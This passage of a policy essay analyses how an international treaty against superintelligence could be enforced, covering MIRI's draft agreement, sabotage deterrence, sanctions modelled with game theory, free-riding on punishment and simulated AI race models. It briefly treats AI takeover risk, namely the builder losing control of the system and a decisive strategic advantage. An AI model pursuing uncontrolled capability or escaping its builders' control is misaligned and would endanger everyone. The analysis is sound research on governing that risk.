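Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks that if it builds the system, it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, because that carries the lower risk. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision, which supports their case for cooperation. But the United States would have to believe that China would comply, and a credible penalty for cheating is one way to achieve that.

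The argument is weakest after a state has cheated. In a trust dilemma, the best reply to a state that races is to race as well, so the other members would punish the violator by ending the agreement and bringing about the outcome they signed it to prevent. They need a response that hurts the violator, or stops its project, while everyone else keeps to the limits.

### A council of two, backed by force

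MIRI's draft agreement puts the two strongest states in charge of responding to violations. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. If the council found a violation under Article XI, it could require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

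Article XII defines protective actions to include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. States should use them only as a last resort and, outside emergencies, should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes protective action has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards.

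A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later pursued superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it.

The best argument for this design is that force can stop a forbidden training run by destroying the data centre, whereas a sanction penalises the run but leaves the government to decide whether to continue. Force also works faster. MIRI concedes that a violator might need little time to build superintelligence, since the draft lets countries keep their AI chips, and an embargo on new chips could take years to hurt. The draft also makes an attack easier by requiring states to gather their large clusters in declared sites that others can watch and, if necessary, disable.

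MIRI's precedents, however, involve much weaker targets. The United States and Israel reportedly made Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. North Korea is a more worrying precedent because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons under UN sanctions, and MIRI acknowledges that the consequences were not enough to stop it. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a country with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads, so a violator might reasonably doubt that anyone would do it.

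In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that nuclear rivals could nevertheless deter each other from aggressive bids for dominance through AI. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. If one state made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Each state would expect this and hold back. The threat needs no treaty, because a rival would have its own reasons to carry it out.

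The two plans differ mainly in what triggers an attack. Under deterrence by sabotage alone, each government judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Under MIRI's draft, both sides know the numerical limit in advance and inspectors supply much of the evidence, so an attack is less likely to result from a misunderstanding. The draft also forbids the attacker to build superintelligence. MIRI doubts that deterrence alone would be enough, because some powerful actors will remain convinced they can win the race. It wants states to make unsafe superintelligence impossible to build.

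Either plan could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman count an attack on data centres among the main dangers of a race, partly because the attacker may persuade itself that the fighting will stay limited. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could make states quicker to strike in a crisis. A treaty would reduce this risk by making surprises rarer, but it would also give a state wanting to attack a ready-made justification.

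### When the violator sits on the council

MIRI's draft leaves open who should respond to a breach by the United States or China, the kind that would matter most. Suppose Chinese officials have good evidence that an American data centre is hiding a forbidden run. A challenge inspection, which the inspected state must allow at short notice, needs the consent of the whole council, including the United States. A formal finding of violation and a call for sanctions appear to need it too. Neither the council article nor the disputes article requires an accused member to step aside, so the United States could block the case against itself, as it can at the Security Council.

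China could still restrict trade with the United States, and other members could join in, because the draft lets states use trade restrictions and similar measures before they resort to force. But nothing in those articles requires the others to take part or sets how far they should go. The agreement for middle powers would settle both in advance.

China could also sabotage the data centre on its own judgement, because a protective action does not need the council's permission. The council's later review would probably reach no conclusion, because both the attacker and the target would have to agree. The two states would then be close to the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though with better evidence about what each had done.

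The obvious fix is to take away the accused member's vote, which would require a council of more than two. With only two members, the accuser would decide the case alone, and neither government would be likely to sign. The added members could include states that control a chokepoint in the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, and MIRI allows for members with that kind of leverage. Washington and Beijing would have to accept the new voting rule before the agreement took effect, because afterwards the council could amend the agreement only by consensus, and a government already under suspicion would have strong reason to refuse.

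MIRI also mentions an enforcement method that would not depend on a vote, although it left this out of the draft and suggested it mainly to discourage withdrawal. Each side could install switches in its large chip clusters that let the other shut them down permanently. China could then respond to an American breach without the council or a coalition, and the penalty would directly target the forbidden activity. But either side could also use the switches in a war over Taiwan, and so could a hacker who had stolen the codes. A government planning to cheat would also try to disable the switches in its own clusters first.

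## Whether any penalty can outweigh the gain from breaking an AI agreement

Sanctions would leave a violator's AI project running, whereas a switch that shut down its chips would end it. A government considering cheating will therefore compare the harm from sanctions with the project's possible benefits. Game theorists have a standard way to make this comparison for states that deal with each other repeatedly.

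### How much the future has to matter

Suppose that every year two states each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it. Three payoffs matter:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets in a year when it cheats and the other complies.
- *R*, the reward, is what each state gets in a year when both comply.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each state gets in a year when both break the agreement.

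If *T* is larger than *R*, *R* is larger than *P*, and a state that complies alone does worst of all, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, says that the usual argument for racing to build advanced AI has this form. If the states play only once, both cheat. If they play every year, each can threaten to stop complying for good once the other cheats.

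Whether the threat works depends on the weight, *w*, that a government gives to payoffs next year compared with payoffs this year, where *w* is between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today, and a payoff in two years for 81 percent. A government gives the future a low weight if it is impatient or doubts that the agreement will survive.

A state that always complies gets *R* every year, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). A state that cheats gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which adds up to *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good when

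*R*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so a government will comply if it values next year at least half as much as this one. Most governments probably do. If AI raises *T* to 20, the fraction becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. Even a perfectly patient government would then cheat if it thought the agreement had more than about a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each year anyway.

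Sanctions help by lowering *P*. To bring the required weight back to 0.5 when *T* is 20, the coalition would have to lower *P* from 1 to −14. The violator would then be 17 worse off each year than if it had complied, compared with 2 in the original game. Members could also raise *R* by making the agreement more valuable to those who keep it.

A delayed response makes the condition stricter. If the violator collects *T* for *n* years before anyone responds, *wⁿ* has to reach the fraction. Responding after two years instead of one raises the required weight from 0.5 to 0.71 when *T* is 5, and from 0.89 to 0.95 when *T* is 20.

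This assumes that the other states can still punish the violator later. If cheating gives the violator a lead that nobody can reverse, it receives *T* every year instead of the *R* it would get by complying. Because *T* is larger, no value of *w* is high enough to deter it. Patience even makes cheating more attractive, since a government that cares more about the future has more to gain from a permanent lead.

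### A project that finishes before the sanctions hurt

The following numbers are only illustrative. A state begins a forbidden project that would take 18 months. Inspectors discover it, the other members argue about what to do, and sanctions begin in month 12. The sanctions cost the violator 3 percent of GDP a year, a severe loss that is slightly larger than the fall in American output in 2009. If the project succeeds, it is worth 10 percent of GDP a year.

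By month 18 the violator has lost 1.5 percent of a year's GDP. After that it gains 10 percent of GDP a year and loses 3 percent, so it recovers its earlier losses in less than three months. The table covers the ten years from the start of the project, in percent of one year's GDP, and excludes the project's cost.

| | Success | Gain | Cost of sanctions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions from month 12 | Month 18 | 85 | 27 | +58 |
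| Sanctions from the first day | Month 18 | 85 | 30 | +55 |
| Supply cut makes the last six months of work take two years | Month 36 | 70 | 27 | +43 |
| Supply cut stops the project in month 12 | Never | 0 | 27 | −27 |

Punishment alone does not deter this government. Imposing sanctions faster barely changes the result, and the sanctions would have to cost more than 9 percent of GDP a year to cancel the gain from breaking the agreement. The project would be worth trying even with a one-in-three chance of success.

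To make the project a loss over ten years, the supply cut would have to stretch the last six months of work to more than six years. The violator would therefore expect a loss only if it expected the cut to stop the project or nearly stop it. Strategists call this kind of deterrence "deterrence by denial", as opposed to "deterrence by punishment". A shorter delay can still give the other members time to negotiate, prepare defences or wait for a change of government.

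How much a coalition could slow a violator's project depends partly on whether the violator is ahead or behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) modelled a pause between two rival AI powers, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 percent, to represent hardware restrictions, lengthened that to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it absorbed the leader's ideas lengthened it to 14.9 months. Because the second cut was twice as deep, these figures don't show that guarding secrets works better than withholding chips. By the paper's simpler formula, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or its copying adds about 0.6 months. A violator already in the lead would have nobody to copy, so hardware would matter more.

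The effect of a supply cut would probably fade too. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that deterrence might slow AI progress but could not plausibly halt it permanently. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

### When the project endangers its own builder

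The example has so far assumed that the project threatens only other states. Suppose instead that in month 18 the builder might lose control of the system, and that this would destroy its whole economy for the rest of the ten years. The loss would be 850 percent of a year's GDP, ten times what the builder stood to gain. Without sanctions, the project would be worth starting if the chance of losing control were below about 9 percent. The sanctions in the example lower that limit to about 6 percent, so they would change the decision only of a government that put the chance between about 6 and 9 percent.

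The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the same trade-off for two states. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of disaster, a figure drawn from surveys of AI experts, and calculates how bad losing control must be, relative to the value of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. For equally capable rivals who expect the winner to take everything, its formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 times the value of winning safely if the rival also pauses (with the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty) and about 8.9 times if the rival races.

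The model contains no penalties, but one is easy to add. If a coalition could impose a penalty on a lone racer equal to a tenth of the value of a safe win, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A modest penalty could therefore matter a great deal to a government already worried about losing control.

The formulas also suggest that the state behind is harder to restrain. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it will pause alongside its rival as long as it thinks disaster is at least about 0.04 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower will pause only if that ratio is above 3.1. But a pause in this model only makes development safer, so the leader still expects to reach superintelligence first. A treaty that ruled out superintelligence indefinitely would remove that prospect, and the leader might then be just as tempted to cheat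 as the follower.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the danger is great enough, *T* falls below *R* and the states need only trust each other. In a RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The danger of a race also weakens one kind of punishment. In Gan's game, a state that catches its rival cheating restarts its own AI programme. Under the risks in his scenario, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader preferred to stay paused and let the rival go ahead. Its threat to restart became credible only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. Export controls have an advantage here because members can impose them without building anything dangerous.

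An older model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), shows why penalties can fail to address what tempts people to take risks. It simulates teams racing through a fixed number of steps towards AI supremacy in some field. A team that skips safety work moves faster but might suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing best.

If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two unsafe teams do worse than two safe ones when the chance of disaster is above 33 percent. But an unsafe team that faces a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, all the teams would be better off if they all worked safely, but most work unsafely.

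Han and colleagues also modeled a chance that unsafe teams would be caught at each step and lose that step's earnings. They then extended the penalty to all the remaining steps. The longer penalty made no difference in a short race. With their settings, the earnings at stake over 100 steps were at most 400, while the final prize was 10,000, and getting caught never took away the prize. In a long race, where the earnings mattered more than the prize, the longer penalty worked as well as certain detection.

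The teams in this model resemble companies more than governments, and they don't negotiate, but the comparison with sanctions is still fair. Tariffs on a violator's ordinary exports reduce what it earns before it reaches superintelligence, and a government close to that point may not care about those earnings.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modeled the same race on networks. They found less unsafe work when a few teams had many more connections than the rest, so regulators might need to influence only those few. This could help with companies, but it is little help in a race between two superpowers.

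### Whether the lead would be decisive and last

The strongest objection to sanctions is that a successful violator could ignore them permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. Some writers expect the first country with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything to have this advantage, and foreign governments might fear that the country would use it to threaten their survival.

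*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state that strikes first must expect retaliation, and the more destructive the war would be, the more it must hope to gain for a strike to make sense. In the paper's model, once a state has built an AI that obeys it, its rival has nothing left to retaliate with, so no value of *w* is high enough in this case.

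Other scholars doubt that the lead would be so complete. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Others expect spies to steal the advantage soon.

Gan's results show that whether a breach is decisive depends heavily on how "decisive" is defined. If a follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and nobody responds, it overtakes the leader, which has paused. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The breach is decisive only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can use it to coerce or disarm the other side before the pause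 ends.

Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on which scholars are right, and the evidence about governments' beliefs is mixed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration says it wants global AI dominance, but it has repeatedly loosened export controls, at one point letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to rule permanently would probably not let its main rival buy the means to win. The tighter chip rules of November 2026 suggest the opposite, though they came after many of those sales had become possible.

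Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a race. China's private plans may differ from its public ones.

American and Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026 is more consistent with a belief that AI offers a large advantage than with a belief that it offers a final one. That leaves the coalition some room to deter cheating with penalties, but this may be temporary. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government that does so has little reason either to cheat or to sign a demanding treaty. Evidence strong enough to make it sign could also convince it that the gain from cheating would outweigh the penalty.

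### Whether a coalition could act in time

Gan's game gives the clearest account of how speed affects an agreement. During a pause, both sides stop improving their systems but keep adding chips, and he assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more chips to close the same gap. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither side appears to have advanced.

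A cheat gets *P* if caught in time, which happens with probability *q*, and *T* otherwise. Complying, which brings *R*, is at least as good when *q* reaches (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), the same fraction as in the repeated game. With Gan's illustrative payoffs of *T* = 3.2, *R* = 2.5 and *P* = 1.0, inspectors need to catch 32 percent of attempts in time. With *T* = 20, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, they would need to catch 89 percent.

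Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs both states more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, this point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, compliance becomes more valuable and the point moves to 25.5 months.

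The time needed to respond is just as important. The agreement holds for only 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to act after a finding, and for 10.9 months if it needs two. By the same arithmetic, an agreement would be impossible from the first day if the response took more than about five months. Countries closer to parity have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. All these figures depend on assumed speeds and payoffs, so they are better evidence of which factors matter than of how long a real treaty would last.

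Nobody knows how fast a hidden project would move. Gan took his baseline from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which supposes AI could go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. In his version, the second half of that progress takes about three months.

Coalitions have sometimes acted faster than that. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the invasion was public. A secret training run is more like Iran's nuclear programme, which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found in breach of its inspection agreement in September 2005. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and the European Union's embargo on Iranian oil took full effect only in July 2012.

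Technology could shorten the time it takes to detect a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that could verify compliance almost in real time. According to the paper, the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first adds the least to a state's chance of winning the race. If the other members learned of a breach almost immediately, the violator would have to do something decisive within hours to gain from it.

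Members would still have to agree on a response. They could settle the penalties in advance, as the proposed middle-power treaty would, and avoid most of a delay like the fifteen months the Security Council took to act on Iran. That would work only if each government imposed the penalties it had promised, including those that hurt its own companies.

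## Who pays for punishing: the second-order free-rider problem

A government that has promised to help punish violators must still decide whether to bear its share of the burden when a violation occurs. As in the shared kitchen, each would rather leave the punishing to the others.

Suppose one member has broken an AI agreement, and ten others will each lose 5 (billion dollars, say) if the violation stands. A state that joins the sanctions loses 2 in trade and makes the violator 10 percentage points more likely to give in. Joining is therefore worth a tenth of 5, or 0.5, to that state, which is less than the 2 it loses. The table shows what each state gains or loses compared with nobody acting.

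| States that join | Chance that the violator gives in | Each state that joins | Each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | 90% | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| 10 | 100% | +3 | none |

However many others join, a state ends up 1.5 better off by staying out. If all ten reason this way, nobody joins and each loses 5, when they could all have joined and lost only 2 each. None of the ten has broken a limit on AI, but all are second-order free-riders, and the violator goes unpunished even though none of them supports it.

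Five states that could enforce their promises to one another would each make a small net gain from sanctions, but the five bystanders would gain five times as much. A finance minister would find that awkward to defend at home.

A state with much more to lose than the others might punish a violation alone. If one of the ten stood to lose more than 20, raising the chance of stopping the violation by 10 percentage points would be worth more to it than the cost of 2. That state would probably be China if the United States broke the agreement, and the United States if China did. The smaller members could then leave enforcement to the violator's main rival, and the penalty would look like one more move in the rivalry.

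### When a few suppliers are enough

The calculation changes if a few states control something the violator needs. Suppose that three of the ten make a component that nobody else makes. If all three stop selling it, the violator has to give in, but if even one keeps selling, the sanctions fail. No supplier can therefore leave enforcement to the other two, and each loses 2 by joining the sanctions but avoids a loss of 5.

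Each supplier still has to expect the other two to stop selling. If one keeps selling, the two that stopped lose 2 and gain nothing. Stopping is worthwhile only if a supplier thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that both of the others will stop, because a 40 percent chance of gaining 5 is worth 2. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 63 percent sure of each. That isn't hard for close allies who talk every day. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms that dominate their stages of chip production show that the case is realistic, although their governments have sometimes struggled to agree on chip controls.

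If the violator retaliates, each supplier that stops selling loses another 4. It then loses 6 in total to save 5, so all three suppliers keep selling and the deal fails. If all ten states shared the total retaliation loss of 12 equally, each would lose 1.2. A supplier would then lose 3.2 to save 5, and the deal would hold again.

The violator chooses whom to hit, so the states can share the cost only through compensation. If each of the seven other states pays 1.2, the total is 8.4, and each supplier gets back 2.8 of its 4. But the seven now face the same temptation to free-ride as the original ten. Each refusal adds 0.4 to each supplier's cost. After four refusals that cost would be 4.8, and the suppliers would still prefer to act. A fifth would raise it to 5.2 and end the embargo. Each of the seven would like to be among the four who refuse, and until they settle who pays, the suppliers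 cannot rely on being compensated.

Governments have sometimes solved this problem after the fact. When the Security Council imposed its embargo on Iraq in 1990, Egypt, Turkey and Jordan lost a great deal of trade and income, and the United States organised a group of donor governments to support them. The donors included rich states that badly wanted the embargo to work. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state consult the Security Council about special economic problems caused by the Council's sanctions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

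### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is to punish the states that fail to punish. Staying out of the sanctions in the first example saves a state 1.5, so a penalty above 1.5 would make joining the better choice. If nine states join and one stays out, each of the nine must inflict a loss of only about 0.17 on it. If two join and eight stay out, each of the two must inflict about 0.75 on each of the eight, or about 6 altogether. The remedy is therefore easy to carry out once nearly every state enforces the agreement, but very hard to start.

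In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a rule of this kind a metanorm. The proposal by Trager and colleagues contains one, since a country would lose its certificate if it did not ban trade with uncertified countries. Axelrod tested the idea in a simulation of twenty players. In each round, every player has one chance to cheat. A player that cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each player knows how likely each of the others is to see it and cheats if its "boldness" is greater than that likelihood. A player that sees another cheat can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. A player's "vengefulness" sets how often it punishes. After four rounds, the most successful players leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and a few traits change at random.

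Players lost points when they punished, so those that never did tended to spread, and cheating then spread too. Axelrod's five runs of this version had three quite different outcomes, but he concluded, correctly, that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. He then let players also punish anyone who had seen cheating and not punished it, again taking 9 points from the target and losing 2 themselves. The norm held in all five runs of this version.

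Axelrod ran his model five times for 100 generations, about what a computer could manage in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When players are hardly ever bold, they cheat only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who does see the cheating and fails to punish it is just as unlikely to be seen, so nobody punishes that failure. Vengefulness then declines until a bold player appears and can cheat freely.

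The result also depended on extreme penalties. A player could gain at most 3 a round by cheating, but could lose up to 171 for cheating and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the losses from metanorm punishment to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed that way. They considered the weaker version more realistic, since people who complain to a latecomer seldom complain to colleagues who said nothing.

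Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. With more cheating, players had more chances to find out who was failing to punish it. An AI agreement might offer few such chances, which is a worry. Members might discover a forbidden training run once in ten years or never, and in the meantime no one would learn which governments were prepared to give up trade to punish one. Members could test each other by jointly punishing small breaches, such as a late chip register, but a government that fines a neighbour over paperwork may still refuse to stop selling it chips.

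In Axelrod's model, a single trait also governs both kinds of punishment, so a player that readily punishes cheats also readily punishes those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without that link. Governments plainly lack that link. Germany might well sanction China over a forbidden training run yet do nothing to France for declining to join in.

Another question is who punishes a state that fails to punish the bystanders. Henrich and Boyd (2001) described this regress, which arises because punishing benefits the whole group, including those who don't punish. They argued that it need not go on forever. At each further level there are fewer offenders left to punish, so shirking saves less and less, until even a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to keep people punishing. Governments do copy one another, and a foreign ministry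 can easily decide to join a sanctions list that all its allies have joined, but the first few states to join have nobody to copy.

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) observed in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that cooperators do worse than cheats however many cheats there are, whereas being willing to punish is a disadvantage only when there is somebody to punish. That disadvantage shrinks as cheating becomes rare. States therefore lose nothing by promising to enforce a treaty that nobody breaks, whether or not they mean it, so the promise is poor evidence that they would punish a violation.

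Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* that metanorms can sustain any rule, whether it benefits the group, harms it or does neither. They modelled large populations whose members meet repeatedly in groups, and included "moralists", who punish people for breaking a rule and also for failing to punish. Once moralists are common, anyone who breaks the rule or fails to punish loses more than he saves, even in a large group. This is true whatever the rule is, so the group would find a harmful rule as hard to abandon as a beneficial one.

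A coalition able to force reluctant states to punish a violator of an AI agreement could also force them to punish a state that had complied. Something similar happened in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. The United States then threatened secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties for dealing with the target. Large European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran although their own governments wanted the agreement to survive. An AI agreement would have to guard against this in its rules for when such penalties are allowed, for instance by permitting them only after inspectors outside the coalition's control have found a breach.

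### Paying before anyone has cheated

States could instead pay for punishment before they know whom they will have to punish. Researchers call this pool punishment. In peer punishment, by contrast, individuals punish cheats themselves and pay for it at the time. Pool punishment is like paying taxes for a police force, while peer punishment is like confronting a burglar in person.

Toshio Yamagishi tested such a fund in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986). In each round, every member of a four-person group received money to keep or contribute to the group. The experimenter doubled each contribution and divided it among the other three members. Some groups could also pay into a fund that fined whoever contributed least. Groups with an effective fund cooperated more. The people who trusted others least contributed little when there was no fund but were more willing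 than the rest to pay for one, which is encouraging for an agreement between governments that don't trust each other.

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared peer punishment with a punishment fund in a model whose players copy those who do better. If nobody punishes second-order free-riders, peer punishers do better than players who pay into a fund, because peer punishers spend nothing when nobody cheats. If second-order free-riders are punished, the fund does better. Anyone can see who has paid into a fund, even in a year when everybody keeps the rules, but with peer punishment, second-order free-riders look the same as players who would punish until somebody cheats. The fund is more stable, but it ties up money even in years when nobody cheats.

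*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) tested the prediction with 18 groups of 12 to 14 people, who each played 50 rounds of a game about helping one another. Funds emerged only where second-order free-riders could be punished too. Where they could not, players used peer punishment, which was more stable than the theory had predicted.

In the ten-state example, each state could deposit 1.2 when the agreement takes effect. If a violation occurs, the fund pays 4 to every supplier that stops selling and suffers retaliation. Because the fund covers its other losses, a supplier that expects the other two to act compares only 2 in lost sales with the 5 it will save. The seven other states have already paid, and refusing to support the embargo would not get their money back. If no state cheats, the ten states can return the deposits or keep them in the fund.

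Even with the fund, governments would be tempted to free-ride, but at signing instead of during a crisis. Members have bargaining power at that point, because they can make the deposit a condition of membership and refuse chips, shared computing clusters or market access to a government that has not paid. They can also see that a payment is late long before the money is needed. Collecting the money would still be hard. The United Nations struggles to collect dues that its members are legally bound to pay, and the United States owes more than anyone else. The deposit would also have to reflect the damage a superpower could do in retaliation, and a parliament asked to approve that much might see it as a subsidy to Dutch or Taiwanese industry.

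According to Sigmund, pool punishment emerges in the models only if taking part in the joint project is voluntary. Players can then stay away from a group full of cheats, so the group empties and players who are prepared to punish can start again. This finding transfers badly to AI because a player who stays away in the models harms nobody, while a state that stays outside an AI agreement can train whatever it likes and everyone else has to live with the result.

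### Punishment in simulated AI races

One line of work applies these ideas to AI by building on the race model of *To regulate or not*, in which unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. When the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, the unsafe teams take over, leaving everyone worse off.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added teams that always work safely and punish a rival after it skips safety work. Punishing slows the rival but also slows the punisher somewhat. In practice, it might mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. The races are short and between two teams, so the final prize again matters far more than the income along the way.

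Strong punishment helped even when it was very inefficient. Suppose a punisher stops an unsafe rival completely but loses as much speed as it takes away, so that it stops too and neither team ever finishes. Safe work can still spread over the whole range in which the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Each kind of team can win only against its own kind, so the kind that does better among its own has the advantage, and above 33 percent that is the safe kind. Weaker punishment works in only part of the range. If each side loses three-quarters of the unsafe team's original speed, the model's formula favours the punishers only when the chance of disaster is above about 56 percent.

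Han and colleagues pointed out that this differs from ordinary games about cooperation, where punishment has to harm the punisher much less than the cheater. For an AI agreement, the finding suggests that members should not dismiss an embargo merely because it would hurt them as much as the violator, provided that it stops the violator's project. But the simulated punishers always punish as programmed. They cannot weigh their own losses after a rival has cheated and decide to keep trading. The model therefore shows that reliable punishers can do well, but not how a government would become one.

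The second-order free-rider problem appears in this model too. Once the unsafe teams have disappeared, teams that would punish them earn exactly as much as teams that only work safely, so nothing stops the proportion of punishers from drifting down. When few punishers are left, unsafe teams can spread among the safe ones, after which punishers do well again and the cycle restarts. Rewarding safe rivals instead of punishing unsafe ones has a similar weakness, because a safe team that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it. One advantage of rewards in the model is that they don't discourage fast work in low-risk races. Efficient punishment does, even when the chance of disaster is below 33 percent and the teams as a whole would gain by taking the risk.

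To deal with that problem, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let each pair of teams pledge beforehand to work safely. The pledge counts only if both make it, and only a team that breaks a pledge faces punishment. Teams follow one of five strategies:

- Some refuse to pledge and skip safety work openly.
- Some refuse to pledge but work safely anyway.
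- Some pledge and then skip safety work, in the hope of exploiting a partner.
- Some pledge, keep their word and punish a partner that breaks the pledge.
- Some pledge and keep their word but never punish, so they are second-order free-riders.

Teams that openly skipped safety work dominated when the risk was low. Teams that pledged and punished dominated in the lower part of the dangerous middle range. At higher risks, most teams worked safely without needing a pledge. Free-riders who kept their pledge but never punished did not dominate at any level of risk. When punishing others also significantly harmed the punisher, some teams that pledged and cheated survived.

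The defeat of the free-riders is only mildly encouraging, because the race has just two teams. In one version, a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to slow a rival that has broken its pledge by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize. It gains more than it gives up, and there is no third team to leave the punishing to. This describes the United States and China fairly well, since each would gain by slowing a rival that had cheated. It is a poor guide to Indonesia or Canada, which have no prize to win and would have to give up 2 for a one-in-ten chance of benefiting.

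Han and colleagues also replaced the punishing teams with an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, that slows anyone who breaks a pledge. The results were much the same. But this institution doesn't have to raise money or win votes, and it faces no retaliation, so the model assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. The paper leaves the institution's costs to future work.

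Two other assumptions fit states poorly. In these models, a disaster harms only the careless team, which loses its winnings, but an AI agreement exists mainly because of the harm to others. The models also treat teams as interchangeable, but the states that matter in AI are few, very unequal, and tied to each other by defence, trade and migration. South Korea's decision about an embargo would depend heavily on its alliance with the United States, which the models leave out.

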